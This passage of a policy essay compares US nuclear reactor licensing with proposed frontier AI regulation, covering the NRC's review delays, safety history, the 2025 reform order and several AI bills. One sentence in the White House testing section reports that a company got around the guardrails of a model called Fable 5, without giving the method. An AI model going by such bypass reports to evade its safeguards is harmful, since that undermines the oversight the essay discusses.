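Improved fuel offers a more direct safety gain. A supplier usually describes a new fuel, or a new way of analysing it, in a "topical report", which many plants can cite once the NRC has approved it. Mignogna testified that the average review took 14 months until 2006 and 51 months by 2016. One report had been waiting 76 months. A typical reactor refuels every 18 to 24 months, so a plant waiting on a 51-month review missed at least two chances to load the new fuel.

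AREVA had stopped waiting for general approval. Instead, its customers included the same technical material in their own licence amendment requests, so several NRC teams reviewed it separately. Mignogna asked that approval for one plant count when the supplier later sought general approval.

Some of the products were meant to make accidents less dangerous. AREVA expected its first accident-tolerant fuels to give operators a few more hours to respond if a plant lost cooling, and hoped later versions would extend the time to as much as 72 hours. These were a supplier's hopes for its own products, and its testimony does not show how many of the slowly reviewed reports were about safer fuel or how complete they were when submitted. Mignogna wanted the first test pieces in reactors in 2019, and utilities did load test fuel from several suppliers in 2018 and 2019. Slow reviews did not stop the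 experiments, though they could still delay wider use.

At the same meeting, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists presented a 2015 internal NRC survey in which many staff said they felt great pressure to meet performance targets rather than produce good work. If they were right, tighter deadlines alone would have been a poor way to fix slow reviews.

### Building Vogtle to a certified design

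The NRC issued the combined licence for Vogtle 3 and 4 on 10 February 2012 (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023, *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process*). The builders then had to match the certified design. To depart from the most important information, called Tier 1, they needed both an exemption and a licence amendment. They could change much of the supporting detail in Tier 2 after a check similar to the one in section 50.59, but some marked Tier 2 items also needed approval.

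This caused trouble almost at once. The steel reinforcement planned for the base of Unit 3 did not match the certified design, and the owner needed an amendment before it could pour the concrete. Many more amendments followed. The NRC now acknowledges that some of the Tier 1 requests "may not have been important to safety", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

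Applicants share the blame. The NRC found that some had put more into Tier 1 than they needed to. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting builders make certain departures from Tier 1 descriptions without an exemption.

In October 2026, after both Vogtle units had been running for more than two years, the NRC renewed the certification of their design, the AP1000, and updated it to incorporate lessons learned (POWER, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026). Certifications now last 40 years instead of 15, which removes most of the cost of renewal but also a regular occasion for updating a design.

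### What an owner weighs

When a change reopens part of the approval, the owner has to count the cost of the review as well as the cost of the equipment. Suppose a better part costs $2 million to buy and install, and would save the owner $3 million over the plant's life. Operating plants don't get the discount for advanced reactors, so they pay the NRC at least $296 per staff hour. A 3,000-hour review would cost nearly $900,000, and paying for its own analyses would probably use up the rest of the owner's $1 million gain, so the owner keeps the old part.

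The risk of delay makes this worse, because a refuelling outage is often the only convenient time to install new equipment, and a late approval can postpone the work until the next one. The owner's calculation also leaves out the public's share of the safety benefit. The NRC could order the change on the public's behalf, but then the backfit rule would apply, and a modest improvement may not count as "substantial". A company that needed new approval for each update to an AI model would face the same calculation.

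### Changes that went wrong

Engineers have good reasons to want changes checked. In 1974, managers at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, removed a leaking reactor vessel and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no qualified engineer had properly designed. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test that the plant's managers had treated as an electrical matter and had not properly reviewed for its effect on the reactor. The reactor also had serious design flaws, but a review might have kept the operators away from the conditions that exposed them. Section 50.59 covers tests as well as changes to equipment.

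The San Onofre plant in California is a closer parallel, because its owner did use section 50.59. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in both reactors in 2010 and 2011 with a modified design. It concluded that the new generators required no license amendment except for changes to the technical specifications. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked a small amount of radioactive material, and inspectors found severe wear in many other tubes. The supplier's computer model had underestimated the conditions that made the tubes vibrate. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. An NRC review might not have caught the error either, but the case shows that a replacement meant as an improvement can introduce a new kind of failure, which is the risk that section 50.59's criteria on new possibilities are meant to address.

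Small changes can also add up. Under section 50.59, the owner compares each change with a safety report that already reflects earlier changes. Ten changes that each raised the chance of an accident by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent, even though each might count as minimal.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal could help with this by letting owners use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change increases risk no more than minimally. An owner with a good model of the whole plant could see the total increase in risk from all its changes as well as the increase from each one, but the NRC would have to ask for that total. The option would help less with a safer part that can fail in a new way, because the criteria on new possibilities don't allow minimal increases. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

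## What licensing did for reactor safety, and what loosening it has shown

The United States has had no serious reactor accident since Three Mile Island in 1979. Many experts credit strict regulation and the industry's safety culture, according to the investigative news outlet ProPublica. That record is the best argument for the NRC, but the studies of construction cost count the expense of safety rules without accounting for any accidents the rules prevent.

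A reactor's owner never bears all the losses from a bad accident. Neighbours bear some of them, and so do the owners of other reactors, who may have to close sound plants because the public no longer trusts any reactor. Even a careful company will therefore tend to spend less on safety than everyone else would want. Longstreth and colleagues add that a start-up facing bankruptcy has reason to take larger risks on a demonstration plant that might save it. Licensing changes these incentives because the regulator can refuse permission.

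But besides issuing licences, the NRC inspects running plants, tests their operators, collects reports of faults and fines companies. A good national safety record does not show which of these activities produced it, and most of them do not require anyone to approve a design or method in advance.

### The warning about Fermi 1

The Atomic Energy Commission approved construction of Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor, despite its expert committee's doubts, and labour unions sued to stop it. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the construction permit because the commission would still have to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate.

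The operators tested the reactor at low power for several years. In October 1966, as they raised the power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies melted. The designers had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure.

The committee was right that nobody understood the reactor well enough, and a commission that wasn't also promoting nuclear power might have listened. But the committee had not predicted that a plate would come loose, and a longer review could easily have missed it too. The damage stayed well inside the plant's barriers. Fermi 1 is therefore better evidence that reactors need several barriers than that reviewers can foresee what will go wrong.

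### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had been licensed to operate for just over a year when a valve stuck open and the operators misread the slow loss of water. Licensing deserves some credit for limiting the accident, because the containment building that the rules required helped keep most of the radioactive material inside.

It could do little about the operators' mistake. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there cut back the emergency water because an instrument reading led them to think the system was too full. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so when the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the water for the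 same reason.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. Until then, the agency had tried to regulate "power plants not people" and had largely left safe operation to plant owners. The commission also warned that a very large and complicated body of rules can harm safety, because companies and officials start to treat compliance as proof that a plant is safe. Today's critics of the NRC make a similar complaint, but most want less regulation, while the commission wanted better oversight.

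The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It stationed two resident inspectors at every plant, tightened requirements for operators and their training, revised emergency planning and opened an office to study data from operating reactors. By 1987 it was issuing eight times as many fines as in 1978. Plant operators said in a 1981 survey that the stream of new orders and reports distracted them from running their plants safely.

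The industry also began to police itself in December 1979, when the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO evaluates each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. It keeps its ratings confidential, but the chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. Utilities accept this because an accident at the worst plant could close all the others.

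In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant had a valid licence the whole time. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left. INPO can also raise its standards without a federal rulemaking, so it can more easily keep up with new practice. However, INPO's secrecy makes its work hard for outsiders to judge, and INPO might have had less influence at Peach Bottom if the NRC had not already closed the plant.

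### Better performance and its causes

A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all the time. In the 1980s American reactors averaged just over 60 percent, compared with 68 percent in France and Japan and 74 percent in Germany. By 2000 American plants had begun to exceed 90 percent. A reactor that goes from 60 to 90 percent produces 50 percent more electricity.

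Measures more closely tied to safety improved as well. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. The NRC's annual exposure reports show the average yearly dose to all workers at a reactor, added together, falling from about 790 person-rem to about 120 over the same period. (A person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person.)

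Stricter NRC oversight probably caused some of this improvement, but INPO was working on the same problems at the same time. Utilities also learned to refuel faster and less often. Some of the low output in the 1980s came from shutdowns to install equipment that the NRC required after Three Mile Island, so output later rose partly because that work ended. Owners closed several weak plants in the 1990s, which raised the average. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that competitive electricity markets and the concentration of reactors in fewer companies were associated with a further 10 percent improvement in operating performance, mostly from fewer and shorter outages.

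These improvements came at plants that were already licensed. The original licensing reviews may have helped by approving sound designs, but they cannot explain why the same reactors ran so much better 15 years later.

### Grading problems by risk

In the 1990s, both the nuclear industry and Congress criticized how the NRC oversaw plants. In a 1994 study that several utilities commissioned from the consultants Towers Perrin, 41 percent of surveyed plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. Three years later, Congress's audit agency made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its regulation on risk and results.

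The NRC suspended its old system of assessment, tried a new one at eight reactors and introduced it everywhere in 2000 as the Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors and plant data flag problems, and the NRC grades each problem by how much it matters to safety. For many equipment problems, the grade depends on how much the problem raised the chance of damage to the core:

| Grade | Added chance of core damage per year |
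|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | Above 100 in a million |

Suppose a pump is broken for 30 days before anyone notices, and while it is broken it adds 30 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. Averaged over the year, the added risk is 30 × 30/365, or about 2.5 in a million, so the finding is rated white and the plant gets extra inspections. A missing signature that adds no measurable risk is rated green, even if it clearly breaks a rule.

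Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new process, but its first years also exposed a weakness. In March 2002, workers inspecting Davis-Besse for cracks found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The plant's performance indicators had been green, and its good figures for output and reliability had not revealed the corrosion. The NRC's staff had considered ordering an earlier shutdown for the inspection but let the owner run the plant until February, partly because of pressure to keep producing electricity.

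The speed of the change matters as much as its results in judging whether licensing freezes safety practice. The NRC replaced its whole system for overseeing operating plants about two years after Domenici's threat, and no plant had to reopen its licence, whereas replacing the compulsory parts of the emergency cooling calculation had taken fourteen years.

### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. In it, he argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. He gave the agency nine months to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it. He also told it to cut staff, though not necessarily in reactor licensing.

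The order gives the NRC 18 months to make a final decision on a new reactor and one year to decide whether to extend an old one's life. It enforces these limits by capping the hourly fees the NRC may collect. Because the agency gets most of its budget from fees, it would lose money on a slow review. The cap removes any temptation to prolong a review, but it also gives managers a financial reason to stop asking questions. Longstreth and colleagues warn that short deadlines without enough staff have led officials at other agencies to delay the official start of a review.

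The NRC missed the first deadline for most of its rules. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a web page last updated on 12 March 2026, lists 28 rules, of which the agency had by then completed three and proposed two more. Several later dates also slipped:

| Rule | Date planned in March 2026 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Test data from other departments (proposal) | 9 April | 2 April |
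| Licensing of very small reactors (proposal) | 23 March | 1 May |
| Main reactor licensing package (proposal) | 20 April | 1 July |
| Radiation protection (proposal) | 30 April | 1 July |
| Role of the expert committee (direct final rule) | 30 June | 17 November |

The NRC plans to finish the main licensing package on 29 December 2026, five weeks after the 18-month deadline. This is still very fast by the usual standards of the agency, which took more than seven years to complete Part 53 after Congress passed the law requiring it.

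### What the new rules loosen

POWER describes the main package as a 553-page document that combines 17 measures. The rules it would revise include the one on what an application must contain, most of which has not changed since 1968, and the quality assurance rules, which date from 1970. It would also let applicants propose alternatives to fixed limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure without asking for an exemption. ANS reports that NRC officials expect savings of up to $1.86 billion for the agency and the industry.

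Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, called the approach "optionality". The agency would leave the old methods in place and offer new ones beside them, as it did for emergency cooling in 1988. This is a practical way to end a method freeze, because nobody has to redo an approved analysis, but it also means that many companies may never switch. Nieh worries that the new programmes could be so hard to use that later applicants avoid them.

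The package loosens the rules for owners more than for the regulator. Owners could make more changes without approval, while the NRC would find it harder to demand changes to a certified design during construction. Renewed operating licences could last 40 years instead of 20, so the re-examination of old plants at renewal would happen half as often. *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) describes a further proposal, from September, to remove the expiry date from standard design approvals. These changes may help designs improve, but they could also keep today's safety requirements in place for longer.

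The radiation proposal would keep the existing dose limits but use graded numerical thresholds in place of the open-ended duty to reduce doses as far as reasonably achievable. Worker doses fell by about 85 percent between 1980 and 2000 while that duty was in force, although better maintenance and shorter outages also lowered them. The health benefit of further reductions is uncertain. The NRC said in 2021 that it was generally impossible to detect any increase in disease at very low doses.

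In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the work of its expert committee, the same body that had doubted Fermi 1. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the committee will no longer have to review 85 coming licence renewals, saving about 87.5 hours on each. That is roughly two weeks of one person's work, which is hardly a "bottleneck", though waiting for a committee meeting may add more delay than the review itself. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

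Novel designs will still go to the committee, so a reactor like Fermi 1 would get the same scrutiny. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which interviewed current and former committee members, had concluded that the committee's reviews were valuable for new designs and generally not useful for familiar ones. More worryingly, the committee loses its power to begin general safety studies without the commissioners' approval. An independent group that can investigate a problem nobody has asked about is one remedy for a search slowdown, and it costs applicants little.

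### Five test reactors

A separate order of May 2025 let the Department of Energy authorise test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. The aim was for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026), the department chose 11 projects in August 2025. Four reactors met the deadline, the first on 4 June. A fifth reached criticality in August. It was built in Texas by Oklo, whose application for a power reactor the NRC had denied in 2022.

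Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), who support the programme, argue that private projects with government help are the fastest way from a design to a demonstration. The first reactor started within ten months of its selection, which supports their case on speed and is some of the best evidence that licensing had caused a search slowdown. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, told ProPublica that licensing and a shortage of sites had previously made it very difficult to build and test a reactor in the United States. But the department also gave each company a team to guide it through the bureaucracy and relaxed its own safety rules, so removing the need for an NRC licence was only one of several changes.

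The results provide much less evidence about safety. The Department of Energy (2026) said the first test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". The test ran at zero power, meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. It could check the designers' calculations of the chain reaction, but not how the fuel behaves when hot or whether the cooling works in an accident. Very little radioactive material builds up in such a test, so there is also hardly any of the leftover heat that melted the core at Three Mile Island.

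The department also promotes the reactors whose safety it judges, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 1974. Its secretary, Chris Wright, sat on Oklo's board until the Senate confirmed him. The NRC's later review is therefore an important check, but Trump ordered the NRC to look only at new risks, not those the department had already addressed.

The rule that the NRC finished in October 2026 is more cautious. Applicants may use a test reactor's data and authorisation as evidence, but must show how these satisfy the NRC's own requirements and account for any differences in design, site or hazards. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the agency received 136 comments on its proposal and then clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement. The rule was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations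 completed under the order, 17 months after Trump signed it.

### Overdue repair or lost independence

Supporters of the changes can point to faster reviews. Longstreth and colleagues cite early data showing that, for requests to raise the power of existing reactors, review schedules were 40 percent shorter and about 90 percent of reviews finished early. Brett Rampal, who works for an energy investment consultancy, told ProPublica that the NRC had been "frozen in time" and needed to move quickly.

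Much of this improvement began before the order. The NRC started holding workshops on faster power-increase reviews in 2024, the year Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, and it finished the Kemmerer review early under the old rules. Better management and pressure from Congress evidently achieved a good deal without a full rewrite of the rules.

The argument that the NRC has lost its independence is based on who now makes its decisions. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had fired an NRC commissioner. The White House now reviews the agency's draft rules, and the NRC can no longer publish early drafts for engineers and the public to criticise. ProPublica obtained records of a meeting at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer who became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to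 do". Some NRC staff said they now hesitate to raise concerns that the industry or the White House would dislike.

The agency also lost 443 people and gained 57 between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The losses were especially heavy among reactor safety staff and those with ten or more years' experience. Performance-based rules require experienced staff more than prescriptive rules do, because judging an unfamiliar method takes more experience than checking whether an applicant used the prescribed number.

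Both sides have a point. Many of the rule changes answer complaints that engineers made for decades, but some of the sharpest objections to how the government is making them come from people who want easier licensing. Scott Morris, who retired in 2025 as the NRC's second-ranking career operations official, voted for Trump twice and supports his goals for nuclear power, but he calls the political influence over the agency's decisions dangerous. A rule the NRC adopted under orders is also easier for the next president to attack, and a company planning a plant to run for 60 years needs rules that will last.

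### Why the safety effect will stay unclear for years

Serious accidents are too rare to show soon whether the changes have made reactors less safe. Suppose each of about 95 American reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. The chance of five years without such an accident is then about 95 percent. If the new rules doubled the risk, that chance would still be about 91 percent. Even 20 years without an accident would be likely in both cases, at 83 and 68 percent.

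Smaller faults happen more often and could give an earlier warning, but the number found depends partly on how hard inspectors look. Draft rules that circulated inside the NRC would cut inspection time for emergency preparedness by 56 percent. If inspectors then found fewer faults, the plants might have improved, or the inspectors might have had less time to look.

It is just as uncertain whether the new options will lead to better designs. Gayed reports that by November 2026 the NRC had received no applications under Part 53, and that no pilot company had yet put its test results through a full commercial review.

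## What current proposals would require of AI developers

While the NRC loosens its rules for reactors, members of Congress are drafting rules for frontier AI models. Only some of their bills would create a licence. A developer that needs a licence has to wait until the agency grants it, whereas one that only risks a stop order can go ahead unless the agency intervenes.

### Licences to train and licences to release

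*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance. One enforcement option was "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". Some of the paper's 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

An agency would have different evidence for each kind of licence. Before training there is no model to test, so officials could judge only the company's security, its plans and its results with earlier models. Before release they could test the finished model. The NRC's two-step process divides the work in a similar way. But a trained model can do harm before its release if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally, so several recent bills also cover internal use.

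Anderljung and colleagues asked for a standard-setting process that could change quickly, rather than tests fixed in law. They acknowledged that some of the practices they recommended, including the use of state-of-the-art alignment methods, still needed development.

A Senate framework from the same year, issued by the office of Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was more definite. It proposed that an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Applicants would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework's example of a sophisticated model was OpenAI's GPT-4. Newer models have long surpassed it, so a licence requirement set at that level of ability would now cover many ordinary products.

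### Bills with approval or binding standards

The clearest licensing proposal now before Congress is the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and rely on independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess a developer's models and safeguards.

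The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft was out by early December.

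The draft would also give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider the SAFE AI Act stronger than the MONITOR Act, although they describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

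Third Way, a centrist think tank, has proposed a licence without using the word. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) calls for a mandatory review of whether a model is safe to release, and a ban on releasing any model that fails. CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the review. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, and any decision to block or release a model would be temporary and reversible where possible. Sexton denies that he wants to give the government a standing veto, arguing that it already has one, but his plan would still require a favourable decision before each new frontier model came out.

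Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The bill would go further than any licence, because a developer could not get permission for a banned system by proving it safe.

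None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action after the bill was referred to two House committees that day. Trahan has since published a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The original would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call the act the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

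The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a licence for auditors but not for AI developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

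Under the bill, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering and paying a fee. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the developer has to give only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no safety grounds for refusing registration. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A year of penalties would be about 0.2 percent of average yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as very large.

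Large developers would write their own safety frameworks, including the risk thresholds and how they decide whether a model has crossed one. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements by regulation and review them at least once a year. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days after making the change. By contrast, a reactor owner generally has to ask the regulator for permission before adopting a less pessimistic calculation.

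Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). To get a licence, the IVO would submit a plan listing its benchmarks, metrics and methods and explaining how it would keep them up to date. The department would have to find every part of the plan adequate. It would also have to revoke the licence if the "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". The NRC had no such duty to retire the emergency cooling calculation in Appendix K.

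However, an auditor could lose its licence for departing from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, and the bill sets out no procedure for amending a plan. Unless the regulations provided a quick way to amend plans, an auditor that found a better test might hesitate to use it.

The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the NRC does not consider cost when it decides whether protection is adequate. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable, material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Auditors would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The bill sets penalties for a developer that withholds access or fails to respond, but none specifically for continuing to use a model whose safeguards the auditor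 finds inadequate. Regulations could still make some corrections compulsory.

The government's main power would be the emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, whereas an applicant for a reactor licence has to show that the reactor would be safe. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

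A developer could update a model without permission unless one of these orders applied. It would have to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model by the time of release, and the department could demand an extra audit. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This makes it less clear when a retrained model with the same features would need a new report. The department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

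The bill also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the statute, which the department could raise but not lower. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that better data and algorithms can produce a state-of-the-art model without more computing power. If that happened, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover the model.

### Powers to stop a model without licensing it

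Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would impose a duty of care on companies, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

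A pact under discussion in the US Senate might let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty doesn't prescribe a test, so the standard for reasonable steps could change as the industry's methods improved. But by mid-September the senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or published any text. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

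Anthropic's position has varied. In June the company proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to be licensed. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would let the commerce secretary stop a model before having to defend the order.

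OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, would require developers of the most capable models to let CAISI evaluate each one before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the government would have no power to block a release. The developer would make the decision, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. Thresholds would determine which later versions needed a new evaluation.

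Under the blueprint, if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. If CAISI could evaluate ten models a year and companies submitted fourteen, four could be released without a completed evaluation under the blueprint but would have to wait under a licence. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too small for systematic testing, so either unevaluated releases or delays could arise soon.

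### The White House's voluntary tests

The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release and stated that it was not intended to create a licence. The export control directive against Anthropic followed ten days later. Sexton reports that another company had found a way around the guardrails of one of the affected models, Fable 5, and had told officials who took no part in the earlier evaluations. The administration eventually lifted the restrictions but never explained what had made the model safe enough.

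OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. The think tank regards this as government approval in practice.

The Cato Institute calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes pre-approval for AI, but argues that a formal system would at least give companies published reasons and a chance to appeal. Its description is fair for any company that expects retaliation if it proceeds without the government's agreement. The system has no published test method that could be frozen, but developers also cannot tell what evidence would satisfy officials. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force more recently gave frontier developers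 until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Disclosure in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is already in force. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model no later than the model's release, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework, but the company doesn't need permission to release a model. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

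The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Under this chapter, a signatory writes its own safety framework, tests its models with state-of-the-art methods and sends a report to the EU's AI Office at about the time of release. It does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. Because the methods have to be state-of-the-art, the expected tests should change as the field does, without an amendment to the code.

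### The proposals compared

A dash in the table marks a point that press accounts of the proposal leave open, or one that does not apply.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Who must show what | Where the test method sits | How the method can change | When a developer updates a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release | Developer must win approval | Outside verifiers' tests | — | — |
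| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No general permit reported, but government tests come before internal use and release | Model must meet federal standards | Federal standards and government tests | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | None, but large developers must register | Auditor judges safeguards; secretary must justify a stop order | Developer's framework and auditor's approved plan | Developer gives reasons within 30 days; auditor must keep methods current | New public report if the change is substantial; possible extra audit |
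| Senate talks | None reported, but government could block a release | Developer may have to prove reasonable steps | Undecided | — | — |
| Third Way | Release | Reviewer must find the model safe | Reviewer's procedures | CAISI maintains standard procedures | Evaluation continues after release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | None, but an evaluation comes before release | CAISI reports; developer publishes its response | CAISI's methods, developed with companies | CAISI updates them | New evaluation above set thresholds |
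| Anthropic's October bill | None | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators without licences | — | — |
| White House testing | Officially none; release in practice | No public standard | Unpublished | Officials decide | Officials decide |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | No permission available for banned systems | — | Banned traits listed in the bill | — | — |
| California's SB 53 | None | Developer publishes its framework and results | Developer's framework | Developer gives reasons within 30 days | New public report if the change is substantial |
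| EU code of practice | None | Developer reports to the AI Office | Developer's framework, using state-of-the-art methods | Developer revises it and informs the AI Office | Developer updates its report when its safety case no longer holds |

### What they share with reactor licensing

Under the MONITOR Act and Third Way's plan, a developer would need a favourable decision before acting, which is the central feature of reactor licensing. Neither would require a company to get a licence before training a model, whereas a utility must get one before building a reactor. The White House's arrangement works like a licence to release a model, but lacks the published rules and hearings that reactor applicants get.

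The SAFE AI Act has more in common with the NRC's supervision of running plants. Its evaluators would work inside companies much as the NRC's resident inspectors do at reactors. Its binding standards could resemble Appendix K if officials named particular tests in them.

The FRONTIER Act would have officials approve an auditor's methods in advance, somewhat as the NRC approves a fuel supplier's topical report. It would also allow emergency orders, similar to the NRC's power to shut down a licensed plant, which the NRC used at Peach Bottom. The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill contain weaker or less settled versions of that power. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI a role like the NRC's expert committee, which reviews an application but cannot refuse it.

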